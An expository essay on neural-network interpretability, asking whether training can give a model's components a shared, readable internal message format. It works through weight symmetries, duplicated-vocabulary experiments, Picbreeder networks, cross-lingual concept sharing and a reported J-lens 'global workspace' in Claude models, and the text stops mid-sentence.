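# Training neural networks so that their components share a readable internal format

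## The proposal, and why ordinary training gives no pressure for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights, engineers choose a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. They then run gradient descent, in which a program works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the loss, moves every weight a little in the better direction, and repeats this many times. This procedure produces a network that performs the task, but it doesn't explain how the network does so. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain this.

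Most neural networks are made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of weights (a matrix), usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes on the new list. The lists a network computes for a given input are its activations. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, also has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, so later layers can all read what an earlier layer added.

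A component is a part of a network, or one network in a group, that does a distinguishable share of the computation. An interface is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, and a message format is the rule that links the numbers passed there to their meaning. A large model has far too many components for people to decode each from scratch. If the components were built alike, or at least shared a message format, a person who had decoded one could read the rest. Thane Ruthenis, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked whether training could bring this about in a post of 29 December 2022, *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*.

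### Ruthenis's proposal

The post opens with an analogy in which someone has to work out what several unknown programs do from their code. If the programs are in Python, the job is routine. If each was produced by randomly changing machine code until it happened to behave like a useful program, each is organised in its own way, and working out one helps very little with the next. If the programs are all in one language that nobody knows, working out that language may be as hard as working out one of the random programs, but the person has to do it only once. After that, the job is about as easy as with Python.

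Suppose that decoding from scratch takes 50 hours and reading a program in a known language takes one. A hundred randomly generated programs would then take 5,000 hours. A hundred programs in one unknown language would take 150 hours, 50 to decode the language and 100 to read the programs.

Different networks are like the random programs when compared with each other. Ruthenis expects a single network to be closer to the unknown language inside, at least at the interfaces, and argues for this with a story about trade. A Customer wants a sculpture and can provide any package of resources. An Artist can make any sculpture, given the resources for it. The Customer has to send a message specifying one sculpture, and the Artist has to reply with a message specifying one package. If there are only a few sculptures, the two can number them and send the numbers, but "1" must mean the same sculpture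 every time or the trade fails. If there are too many to number, they can describe a sculpture by its features, such as how many people it shows and what expression the first of them wears. The rule for describing each feature then has to stay the same from request to request, so anyone who learns the rules can read every message the pair exchanges.

Two components that depend on each other's results are in much the same position, so they too should end up with a stable format. Ruthenis gives two reasons to target such formats before anything else in a network. Decoding a format makes it possible to read anything expressed in it. Edits to an interface should also be more predictable, because it does little besides carry messages, while changing weights elsewhere often has unforeseen side effects.

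The story requires one Customer and one Artist to keep to their numbering, but it gives no reason why a second pair next door should number their sculptures the same way.

That gap matters most for what Ruthenis calls shards, which are heuristics that switch on in particular contexts. About the simplest example is "if you see bright light, close your eyes". Ruthenis expects an advanced AI model to contain a great many shards, together with a world-model (a store of concepts about how things are), a planner, and a mechanism that settles conflicts when shards favour incompatible actions. The shards all draw on the same world-model and send signals to the same conflict-settling mechanism, but nothing constrains how each shard computes its signals from the world-model. Ruthenis concludes that the shards' internals would resemble the randomly generated programs.

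Ruthenis was less settled about the shards' input format. In the December post, each shard reads the world-model in its own way, with no consistent format. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (14 January 2023), Ruthenis gave the shards consistent inputs as well as outputs, arguing that concepts in the world-model need consistent formatting because the shards and the planner must all be able to access any of them. In both posts, the shards' internals are ad hoc.

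The December post lists research directions near its end. One is to divide the model into modules by hand, training a world-model separately and then a much simpler controller on top of it. Another is to find ways to "incentivize consistent internal structures", so that training pushes some subset of a model's components towards the same high-level structure and people could understand the whole subset at once. Ruthenis posed this as a question and offered no method.

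Ruthenis has since turned to a different project. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, of 22 September 2025, outlines a plan to develop a process that would compress data into a world-model that has no agent attached and is written in a symbolic language people can learn to read.

### Three properties that come apart

The proposal treats three different properties of a network as one. Two components share a message format if the same rule maps the numbers they send, or the numbers they receive, to their meanings. They share an internal structure if they compute their outputs in the same way. A message or a component is readable if a person can state what it means and predict its effect. A network can have any one of these properties without the other two.

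Sorting programs can share a format while working differently inside. *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations* (2023) seeks a general theory of how to simplify a computation without losing what matters in it. It points out that a line of pseudocode reading "sort this list" can specify the input and output exactly without specifying the algorithm. One program might insert the items one at a time into their places, while another might split the list in half, sort the halves and merge them. Both would return the same list. If both wrote their lists in the same cipher and nobody had the key, they would still share a format, but no person could read it.

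For the reverse, take two components that each compare two numbers and pass on the larger. They work identically, but one handles temperatures in degrees Celsius and the other prices in euros, so an output of 21.5 means something different from each. If nobody knows which component is which, neither output is readable. Readability without any sharing is the most common of the three cases outside machine learning. An example is two well-documented programs written by different programmers, with different conventions and algorithms. It is also what interpretability researchers get when they decode a network's components one by one.

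A shared format would make a network easier to read, but would not be enough on its own to make it readable. *Formalizing abstractions of computations* argues that a network's weights are hard to understand both because people think badly in that format and because there are so many of them. Sharing a format helps with the quantity, but the first component is still as hard to decode as before.

A commenter on Ruthenis's post made a related point. One can treat a network as a graph, group its nodes into submodules, and describe only what passes between the submodules, ignoring how each one computes its outputs. This is a legitimate simplification, and researchers often look for groupings in which little passes between the groups. But it seems that people can follow such a description only if what passes between the groups also corresponds to human concepts. The commenter suspected that the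 two requirements might coincide if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the conjecture that efficient learners of many kinds, including people, converge on the same concepts. The commenter offered no proof and left the claim for someone to formalise.

### Why the loss does not favour a common code

Ruthenis asserts that there is no pressure on the insides of shards. We can derive a similar claim about the codes that components use by considering the smallest network that contains an interface.

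Suppose one component multiplies the input x by a weight w to get h = wx, and a second multiplies h by a weight v to get y = vh. If the task is to output y = 6x, any w and v whose product is 6 will do this perfectly.

| w | v | h when x = 5 | y when x = 5 | w² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 13 |
| 6 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 37 |
| −1 | −6 | −5 | 30 | 37 |
| √6 | √6 | about 12.2 | 30 | 12 |
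| −√6 | −√6 | about −12.2 | 30 | 12 |

The loss is zero in all five rows, but the message, h, follows a different code in each. Someone who had learned from the network with weights 2 and 3 that h is twice the input x would see h = 30 in the network with weights 6 and 1 and wrongly conclude that x was 15.

Gradient descent does not steer the weights toward any particular solution of vw = 6. With squared error the loss is (vw − 6)²x². Its slope with respect to w is 2(vw − 6)vx², and its slope with respect to v is 2(vw − 6)wx². Both slopes are zero when vw = 6, so the weights stop moving once they reach this curve of perfect solutions. Where they reach it depends on where they started. When the steps are very small, w² and v² change at the same rate, −4(vw − 6)vwx², so w² − v² keeps its starting value throughout training. A run that starts from w = 0 and v = √5 ends at w = 2 and v = 3, while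 one that starts from w = 0 and v = −√5 ends at w = −2 and v = −3, with every message negated. Engineers draw the starting weights at random, so the code that the network learns also depends on chance. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such conserved quantities and connects them to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged.

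The same holds when the message is a list of numbers. Matrices W and V then replace w and v, so that h = Wx and y = Vh. For any invertible matrix R, changing W to RW and V to VR⁻¹ changes the message from h to Rh but leaves the output the same, because VR⁻¹RWx = VWx. Zhao and colleagues give this result for a network of two linear layers with constant offsets, and *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) applies it to deep linear networks, where every interface has its own R.

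Besides stretching or flipping a message, R can mix its numbers together. Suppose h holds two quantities, a and b. One choice of R sends a + b and a − b instead, so 20 and 5 cross the interface as 25 and 15. The receiving weights recover a as half the sum of these two numbers and b as half their difference, but a person who inspected either number alone could not read off a or b. For a message of 1,000 numbers, R has a million entries that can vary almost freely.

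Suppose one model contains two such pairs, each a sender with its own receiver, and both carry the same kind of information. Applying R to only one pair leaves the loss unchanged. Every model in which the pairs use the same code therefore has a vast family of counterparts, one for each R, in which the codes differ but performance is identical, and the loss provides no gradient from the mismatched models back to the matched one. Transformers have this freedom in their attention heads, the components that carry information between words. A head determines which words to draw on by multiplying a list of numbers from one word, the query, with lists from other words, the keys. Zhao and colleagues show that, in the standard design, one can recode the queries with any invertible matrix if one makes the compensating change to the keys. Each head has its own queries and keys, so one can recode a single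 head without changing the others.

Engineers rarely train on the bare loss. They commonly add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which removes some of the freedom. Among the solutions with vw = 6, the penalty is proportional to w² + 36/w², which is smallest when w⁴ = 36. Both weights then have magnitude √6, as in the last two rows of the table. (The penalty also pulls the product slightly below 6, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Weight decay therefore fixes the scale of the message but not its sign, since √6 with √6 and −√6 with −√6 have the same penalty.

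With longer messages, weight decay still permits every rotation and reflection. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows this for linear autoencoders, which compress their input into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Weight decay on both halves narrows the permissible R from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones, which preserve lengths. The sum-and-difference code above, divided by √2, is orthogonal, so weight decay does not separate the two quantities it mixes. The paper also proves that wherever the slope of the penalised loss is zero, the encoding matrix is the transpose of the decoding matrix (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). This ties each sender closely to its own receiver, but does not tie one sender-receiver pair to another.

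Nonlinear layers reduce this freedom further. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If it acts on h in the scalar network, the weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) still compute the same function, but with (−1, −6) an input of 5 gives h = 0 and an output of 0. ReLU therefore allows positive rescaling but not a sign flip, while the hyperbolic tangent, another nonlinearity, allows a sign flip but not rescaling. With either one, we can still reorder the numbers in a list, as long as we reorder the receiving weights to match. The sum-and-difference trick no longer works, so there is more reason to think that individual numbers have meanings of their own. But one component can still hold a quantity as the 12th number in its list while another holds the same quantity as the 700th, without affecting the loss.

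A designer can choose an architecture that removes some of the remaining freedom. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) uses the term symmetry breaking for any change to a network's computation that leaves fewer settings of the weights representing the same function. Its examples include sparse wiring and linear residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's output, number by number, to a list that bypassed the layer, so reordering only one of them changes the sum. This ties the layer's code to that list's code. Two components end up with the same code only if the architecture ties both to the same thing.

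### Why a common format might arise anyway

There is a decent argument that training can reach a solution with a common format more easily than one without, even if both have equal loss. A commenter on *Internal Interfaces* argued that if modules A and B already exchange messages and module C starts sending to B, it would probably be easier for C to learn something like the existing protocol than for C and B to learn a new one.

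The scalar network confirms this when a second component, C, also sends messages to B. A sends w₁x and C sends w₂z, where z is a second input, and B multiplies their sum by v. The task is now y = 6x + 6z. B's output is v(w₁x + w₂z), which is correct only if vw₁ = 6 and vw₂ = 6, so w₁ and w₂ must be equal. If A and B have already reached weights of 2 and 3, the easiest fix is for w₂ to move to 2. If w₂ started at −1 and v changed to match it instead, v would have to become −6, and A's contribution would become −12x. A's and C's messages can still be recoded, but only together.

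The pressure here comes from the single weight v. If B had a separate weight for each sender, the model would again contain two independent pairs, and the pressure would disappear. How strongly ordinary training favours a common format therefore depends on how much components share the weights that read their messages, and a network with spare capacity can keep those weights separate.

A common format is also more efficient when one result has many uses. If ten senders and twenty receivers use a separate code for each pair, they need up to 200 translations. With a common format they need 30, one for each component. The residual stream of a transformer suits a common format, since a layer can write a result there once and any number of later layers can read it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes a version of this argument for advanced AI. A planner cannot tell in advance which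 facts will matter to a goal, so it needs access to all of them, and this is much easier if the facts are in one format. Ruthenis admitted that the language models of the time did not look like this. Researchers had edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the model still did not mention the tower when the conversation turned to Rome. Ruthenis attributed this partly to the models' limited capability and partly to our failure to see what was there, which may be right but is hard to test.

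Others doubted that pressure for economy produces tidy interfaces. A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, the storage engine of the MySQL database, pointed to one function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables. Twenty years of optimisation had produced it, mostly by reusing whichever existing variable worked, and the commenter expected a neural network to connect similarly to any earlier neuron that carried useful information. A reply noted that the function is a small part of the program, that its comments divide it into five phases, and that each of its conditions uses only a handful of the hundreds of variables available. The reply seems fair about modularity, but neither side had evidence from neural networks. The reuse that the first commenter describes can also lead many parts of a program to depend on the same format without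 anyone planning it.

Trained models provide some evidence for both sides. Researchers have found the same concept learned twice within a single model, but also a shared, partly readable format that arose in Claude, Anthropic's language model.

These savings all apply to the messages between components. In the example with A, B and C, B receives only the number 2z from C. C might double z, add z to itself, or compute 5z and subtract 3z, and B's output and the loss would be the same. A tight limit on the number of weights would discourage the more roundabout methods, but two components can both use few weights and still work differently, as the two sorting programs do. Weight reuse is the one saving that does affect the inside of a component. A transformer applies the same weights at every word of a text, so each component has the same structure at every word. But designers build in this reuse,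 and it does not make two different components alike.

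## When one concept is learned twice

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models with limited capacity on two bodies of text that differed only in their symbols. The models largely learned the same material again for each set of symbols. If the need to save capacity pushes training towards a common format, the effect should be clearest under these conditions.

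Ordinary training data contain many milder cases. The same fact appears in English and Swahili, and the same function in Python and Haskell. Howe and Wingate call it compartmentalization when a model treats such versions as partly or wholly separate. In the worst case, the model stores a full copy of the knowledge for each version. It then learns each copy only from that version's share of the data, so if a version makes up an eighth of the text, the model could need eight times as much text overall to learn it. The copies also use up weights that the model needs for other things.

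### One text in several vocabularies

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an ID number. For each ID, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which it passes to its first layer. Howe and Wingate started from a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and duplicated it up to eight times. If "apple" is token 500 in the first vocabulary, it is token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. They used each vocabulary for an equal share of the text. The embeddings start at random, so the model can learn that 500 and 16,884 are the same word only from the words that tend to appear around them.

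The pair trained transformers of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion weights, on about 131 billion tokens of web text. They compared each with a model of the same design that had only one vocabulary, using the loss on text held out from training. Loss is measured in nats, and an extra 0.1 nats means that the model gives the correct next token roughly 10% less probability. Models with more vocabularies took more steps to reach a given loss and ended with a higher final loss. If the layers handled every vocabulary with the same machinery, the final loss should have matched the single-vocabulary model's. A model of 41.9 million weights with eight vocabularies took five times as many steps as its single-vocabulary counterpart to reach a loss of 4.5.

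A higher loss is only indirect evidence of duplicate copies, because a bigger vocabulary also gives the model more to learn. Two checks strengthen the case. In the first, Howe and Wingate changed what the second of two vocabularies carried. The loss on the first vocabulary's English levelled off too high when the second carried Russian or more English, but when it carried random tokens, the model learned English as efficiently as the single-vocabulary model did. An extra vocabulary therefore does little harm unless it has structure to learn, in which case it competes for capacity.

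In the second check, they gave every copy of a word the same initial embedding and let the copies diverge during training. These models learned as fast as the single-vocabulary model and reached the same final loss. A trained single-vocabulary model could also take on extra vocabularies when given copies of its own embeddings and output weights, and it returned to its old loss within 2% of the original training time. So a shared solution exists, and gradient descent keeps it if training starts there.

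This result goes further than the previous section's argument from the loss, in which matched and mismatched codes did equally well. Here the shared solution has a lower loss, but gradient descent from a random start still doesn't find it. The commenter who expected a new module to adopt an existing protocol assumed that a protocol already existed. None exists when all the vocabularies start at random together, which may be why separate copies form, though Howe and Wingate don't identify a cause.

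### Trying to merge the copies

Howe and Wingate tried the most natural remedy, which is to show the model translations. They mixed in examples that gave a passage in one vocabulary and then repeated it in another. Models learned to translate almost perfectly at every setting, but for most numbers of vocabularies this hardly changed their loss on ordinary text. A model can evidently map one vocabulary onto another without using that map for anything else. The translations helped only with eight vocabularies, and only when there were enough translation pairs. In the billion-weight model, the excess over the single-vocabulary loss stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 nats while pairs made up a quarter of the data or less, and fell to between 0.19 and 0.24 once they made up half.

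Weight decay alone changed almost nothing. Combined with training data that was three-quarters translation pairs, it extended the benefit from eight vocabularies down to six, but not to five.

The most direct remedy was to add a term to the loss that rewards the model when its middle-layer activations for the same passage in two vocabularies are more similar to each other than to those for 31 other passages. The table gives the excess loss, in nats, for a model with 14.7 million weights.

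| Vocabularies | Without the extra term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.07 |

With about 500 passages for comparison instead of 31, the excess for two vocabularies fell to 0.09, so the failure in the first row depends partly on how strong the term is.

Crowding alone doesn't easily explain why eight copies are easier to merge than two. Eight copies do leave less room for waste, but the billion-weight model had 67 times as many weights as the 14.7-million-weight one, and with eight vocabularies the pairs began to help at about the same proportion in both. Howe and Wingate ran most settings only once, so the exact thresholds may not mean much.

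They also tried two cases closer to real data. One used English and Chinese Wikipedia. They compared an ordinary bilingual model with an English-only model and with a bilingual model that had a separate vocabulary for each language. The ordinary model's English loss was much closer to the separated model's than to the English-only model's, which suggests that the two languages shared little. These models had 87 to 620 million weights and trained only briefly, especially the larger ones, so this is evidence about early training.

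The other case used facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as short biographies and as questions and answers. A model with 35 million weights trained only on the biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in them. Training on both formats lowered this to 51.5% with separate vocabularies and 18.8% with one ordinary shared vocabulary. All the models trained on the questions answered nearly all of them. Sharing a vocabulary gave worse results on the biographies than using separate ones because both formats needed the same weights, and the model did not store each fact once for both.

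### Two networks that draw the same skull

Howe and Wingate had to infer the copies from a loss, but in a small enough network one can look for them directly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and plotting any one neuron's activation at every pixel shows what that neuron computes.

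Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to make the next generation. The algorithm started with tiny networks and gradually added neurons and connections. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent led to a skull. Images in that line had left-right symmetry long before they looked anything like a face.

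Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

A network can produce a symmetric picture in different ways. A neuron that computes a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate has the same value at 0.3 and −0.3, so later neurons that build only on it draw both eye sockets from one description. Another network could draw the left and right sockets separately and happen to make them match. The Picbreeder network is close to the first kind, with symmetry in its early layers and separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output.

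In the Picbreeder skull, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the apple, changing a single weight swings the stem. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually smears the picture and breaks its symmetry. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce networks like these copies, in which separate pieces do the same job (fractured) and things that should vary independently affect one another (entangled).

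Such pictures can mislead, because a mixing matrix like R in the previous section would make a tidy code look messy when neurons are viewed one at a time. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the activations along the directions in which they vary most, but the trained skull looked only slightly tidier. They also changed weights in random combinations, and the Picbreeder skull still varied coherently while the trained one did not. Networks built only from ReLU neurons also looked fractured.

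This is good evidence that networks with the same outputs can differ greatly inside, but much weaker evidence about training in general. The side-by-side comparison covers only three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues judged mostly by eye whether a change was meaningful. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the difference, since they cite earlier work in which the evolutionary algorithm, when given a fixed Picbreeder image as its target, produced more bloated networks than the visitors had. Each network was also trained on only one skull, with enough capacity to draw the two halves separately and no training incentive to represent the symmetry of skulls.

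Kumar and colleagues accept that training on very many skulls might unify the two halves, or might just produce more fractured networks with a lower loss. They point to GPT-3, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, which could mean that it has one procedure for adding, or several that all work.

Lehman and Stanley, who helped propose the hypothesis, have since found a measurable consequence. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes how they retrained networks that draw a skull on only part of the picture, moving the mouth open and shut 30 times, and measured the damage elsewhere. The Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while the network trained by gradient descent gradually corrupted it. The Picbreeder network lost this advantage when they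 retrained the networks to draw an X on one side of the skull, which a symmetric code cannot represent.

They also added spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks, connected so weakly that the picture didn't change at first. Adding more of them increased forgetting in every task. Lehman and Stanley think this happens because gradient descent builds new features from the spare neurons, and nothing makes those features fit the existing organisation. A penalty for asymmetric activations during the initial training cut forgetting by 47% on a butterfly picture, but a penalty for the wrong symmetry increased it. Using such a penalty therefore requires someone to know the regularity beforehand.

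*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training a second network to compress the first one's activations and rewarding the first for being easy to compress. The first network's butterfly neurons become visibly more regular. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with both this reward and weight decay reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone. Faster generalisation suggests a better internal solution, but it doesn't show that the model computes each regularity only once.

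### Concepts shared across human languages

Results from larger models are more encouraging. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic reported that asking for the opposite of "small" in different languages activated the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness, and that the model only afterwards put the result into the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did.

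One can test such sharing with a transplant, replacing an activation in one run of a model with one from another run and checking whether the computation still works. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this test at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages. For example, the researchers might average the activations for "mill" as the model translates it from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, then insert that average while the model translates "skirt" from Estonian to French. If the model then writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the average must carry the concept in a form that the model can use to produce French.

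For most language pairs, the transplanted concept came out correctly at least as often as when the model translated the word normally, even early in training. English, which made up half the data for most of training, gained most from the transplants. Russian, with 2–3% of the data, gained less than Chinese, with 3–4%. Some of the gains came from removing ambiguity rather than from better translation. For example, French "avocat" means both avocado and lawyer, and averaging over other languages removed the avocado meaning. The experiment covers single nouns in a fairly small model, and it shows that the languages share a message format, but not that the model processes each language in the same way.

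The best evidence on when models share representations comes from Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*. They trained transformers of about two million weights on invented facts, such as where a person was born, in two made-up languages with different sentence patterns but the same names and places. Every model could recall the facts in the language it had learned them in. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, and was high only in models that had come to represent the same fact similarly in both languages early in training.

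Blum and colleagues traced the difference to two properties of the data. A language is informative if it helps to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities. It is extractable if it is easy to recognise, as Greek is from its alphabet. Recall across languages improved when they added facts that made every answer equally common in both languages, even though none of the added facts appeared in both. Recall was worse when they added the same facts in a way that widened the imbalance. Models that read letter by letter also did better when both languages were in lower case than when one was in capitals. Using ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not help.

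In these terms, Howe and Wingate's vocabularies are as extractable as possible, since every token identifies its vocabulary, but they are not informative at all. The copies still stayed separate, so it seems to be enough that the vocabularies share no words and are easy to tell apart. Real languages share names, numbers and loanwords, so the duplicated vocabularies are a worst case, as Howe and Wingate intended.

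Training can therefore pick up common structure, but whether it produces one representation or two depends on the data, and sometimes on the starting weights. The effect of model size is less clear. Sharing increased with scale in Claude, but the disadvantage of separate vocabularies persisted up to a billion weights, and spare neurons did harm in the skull networks. Larger models usually also train on more and different text, so comparing them with smaller ones doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found almost no sharing between English and Mandarin in GPT-2 and more in multilingual Llama and Qwen models, but GPT-2 had trained mostly on English.

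Even where languages share concepts, the sharing is incomplete. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. In all 32 comparisons, adding the second language shifted English concepts such as "wedding dress" more than changing the random seed did, even after the researchers aligned the models' representations. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found enough overlap that an edit made in one language could carry over to related languages, along with side effects. This overlap is useful but not quite enough to decode a concept once and read it everywhere.

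Models also still fail to recall facts in one language that they learned in another. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), accuracy was 13% lower when the two languages used different scripts. Teaching a model to reason about how names might be spelled in the other script closed much of the gap, so the model had stored at least some of the facts but had trouble retrieving them. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the problem comes from answers varying more in the second language. Combining several answers raised transfer scores by up to 12 points, which would be surprising if the model had no access to the fact in that language. A wrong answer in a second language is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored the concept twice.

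## A shared, partly readable format that arose in Claude

Two languages or two vocabularies are versions of the same material. Ruthenis's question is broader, because a common format would have to serve components that do many different jobs. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported something close to such a format in several Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they found a set of directions in the residual stream, one for each token in the vocabulary, that many parts of the network write to and read from. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers. A component writes a concept by adding some amount of the concept's pattern to the stream, and another component reads it by measuring how much of the pattern is there.

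Nobody trained the models to have this format. It carries only a small part of what they compute, but a person can read much of it as a list of words.

### Translating an activation into words

A transformer makes its prediction by multiplying its last activation by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the same table to activations from earlier layers. It works well near the end of the network, but in earlier layers it often returns meaningless fragments, because it assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way as the last one.

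The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, drops this assumption and first translates the activation into the last layer's code. To build the translation, the researchers ran the model on a text and computed how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at layer l would change each number at the last layer, both at the same token and at every later one. The results form a square table called a Jacobian. They did this for a thousand texts of 128 tokens and averaged the tables into one matrix per layer:

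Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation hₗ, they multiply it by Jₗ, apply the rescaling that the model normally applies at the end (norm), and finish in the usual way:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗ hₗ))

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later, across texts. The averaging matters because an activation may favour a word for reasons specific to a single text. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens.

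In the two-weight network from the first section, translation makes messages agree even when they are written in different codes. There y = vh, so the Jacobian from h to y is v, and translating a message means multiplying it by v. With weights of 2 and 3, an input of 5 gives a message of 10, which translates to 30. With weights of 6 and 1, the same input gives a message of 30, which multiplying by 1 leaves at 30. A real transformer isn't linear, so there the translation is only approximate.

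The J-lens translates each layer separately, so finding readable words at two layers doesn't show that the layers use the same code. The logit lens provides a better check because its vector for a word is the same at every layer. In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens vectors are almost at right angles to the logit-lens vectors. Over roughly the next fifth of the depth, their cosine similarity rises to about 0.7 (1 would mean the same direction), and in the last few layers the two nearly coincide. The vector for a given word therefore changes with depth, so the layers share a code only in a loose sense.

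Each token's J-lens vector at layer l is its row of W_U Jₗ. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any activation could be written as a sum of enough J-lens vectors, and doing so would be uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that are sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting it.

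### One code with several readers

To test whether the network uses these readable words or only produces them as a by-product, the researchers measured how much of two J-lens vectors an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer. After they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

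The researchers also tested whether any direction that encodes the sport would have worked as well. They obtained the model's whole representation of a concept by asking the model to talk about it and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this representation into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%, even though the researchers scaled both changes to the same size. When they swapped the remainders and held the relevant J-space contents fixed, the rate fell to zero, so the remainder had evidently worked only by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

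This test favours the J-space somewhat, because the lens selects directions that lead to words and the task was to say a word. Questions with a hidden middle step are a fairer test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the hidden concept produced the answer matching the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the concept did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the J-space contents were held fixed.

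Swapping the hidden concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept of a spider before it has worked out the number. If the vector for "spider" merely contained some of the vector for "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The best evidence for a common format comes from making the same swap in different tasks. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. This is slightly too strong, because the swap covers every token and many layers, so it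 would also change separate copies if they used the same code. But a common format can involve several copies, as long as the same code works for all the components that read it.

The swap works better for some categories of words than for others. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, it made the matching answer the model's first choice 76 times, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none with number words. Swaps failed mostly when the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its code for them may differ from the vectors for the number words.

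Swapping numbers can work very well in arithmetic, though. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top readout was 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the likely answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead changed the answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The result depended on which step received 63, so each step was calculating with the number, not just passing it on as an answer.

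The concepts that Claude shares between languages also appear in this code. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the readout included the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

### How widely the rest of the network connects to it

A format that many components use should leave traces in the weights. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and an MLP block, which processes each token's activation separately. Gurnee and colleagues fed single vectors of equal length into the next layer's MLP block and divided the size of each output by the size of the output for a typical random vector. For J-lens vectors, this ratio is about 1 in the early layers, rises to roughly 10 in the middle of the network, and falls again at the end. For the vectors that individual MLP neurons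 write, it stays near 1 throughout.

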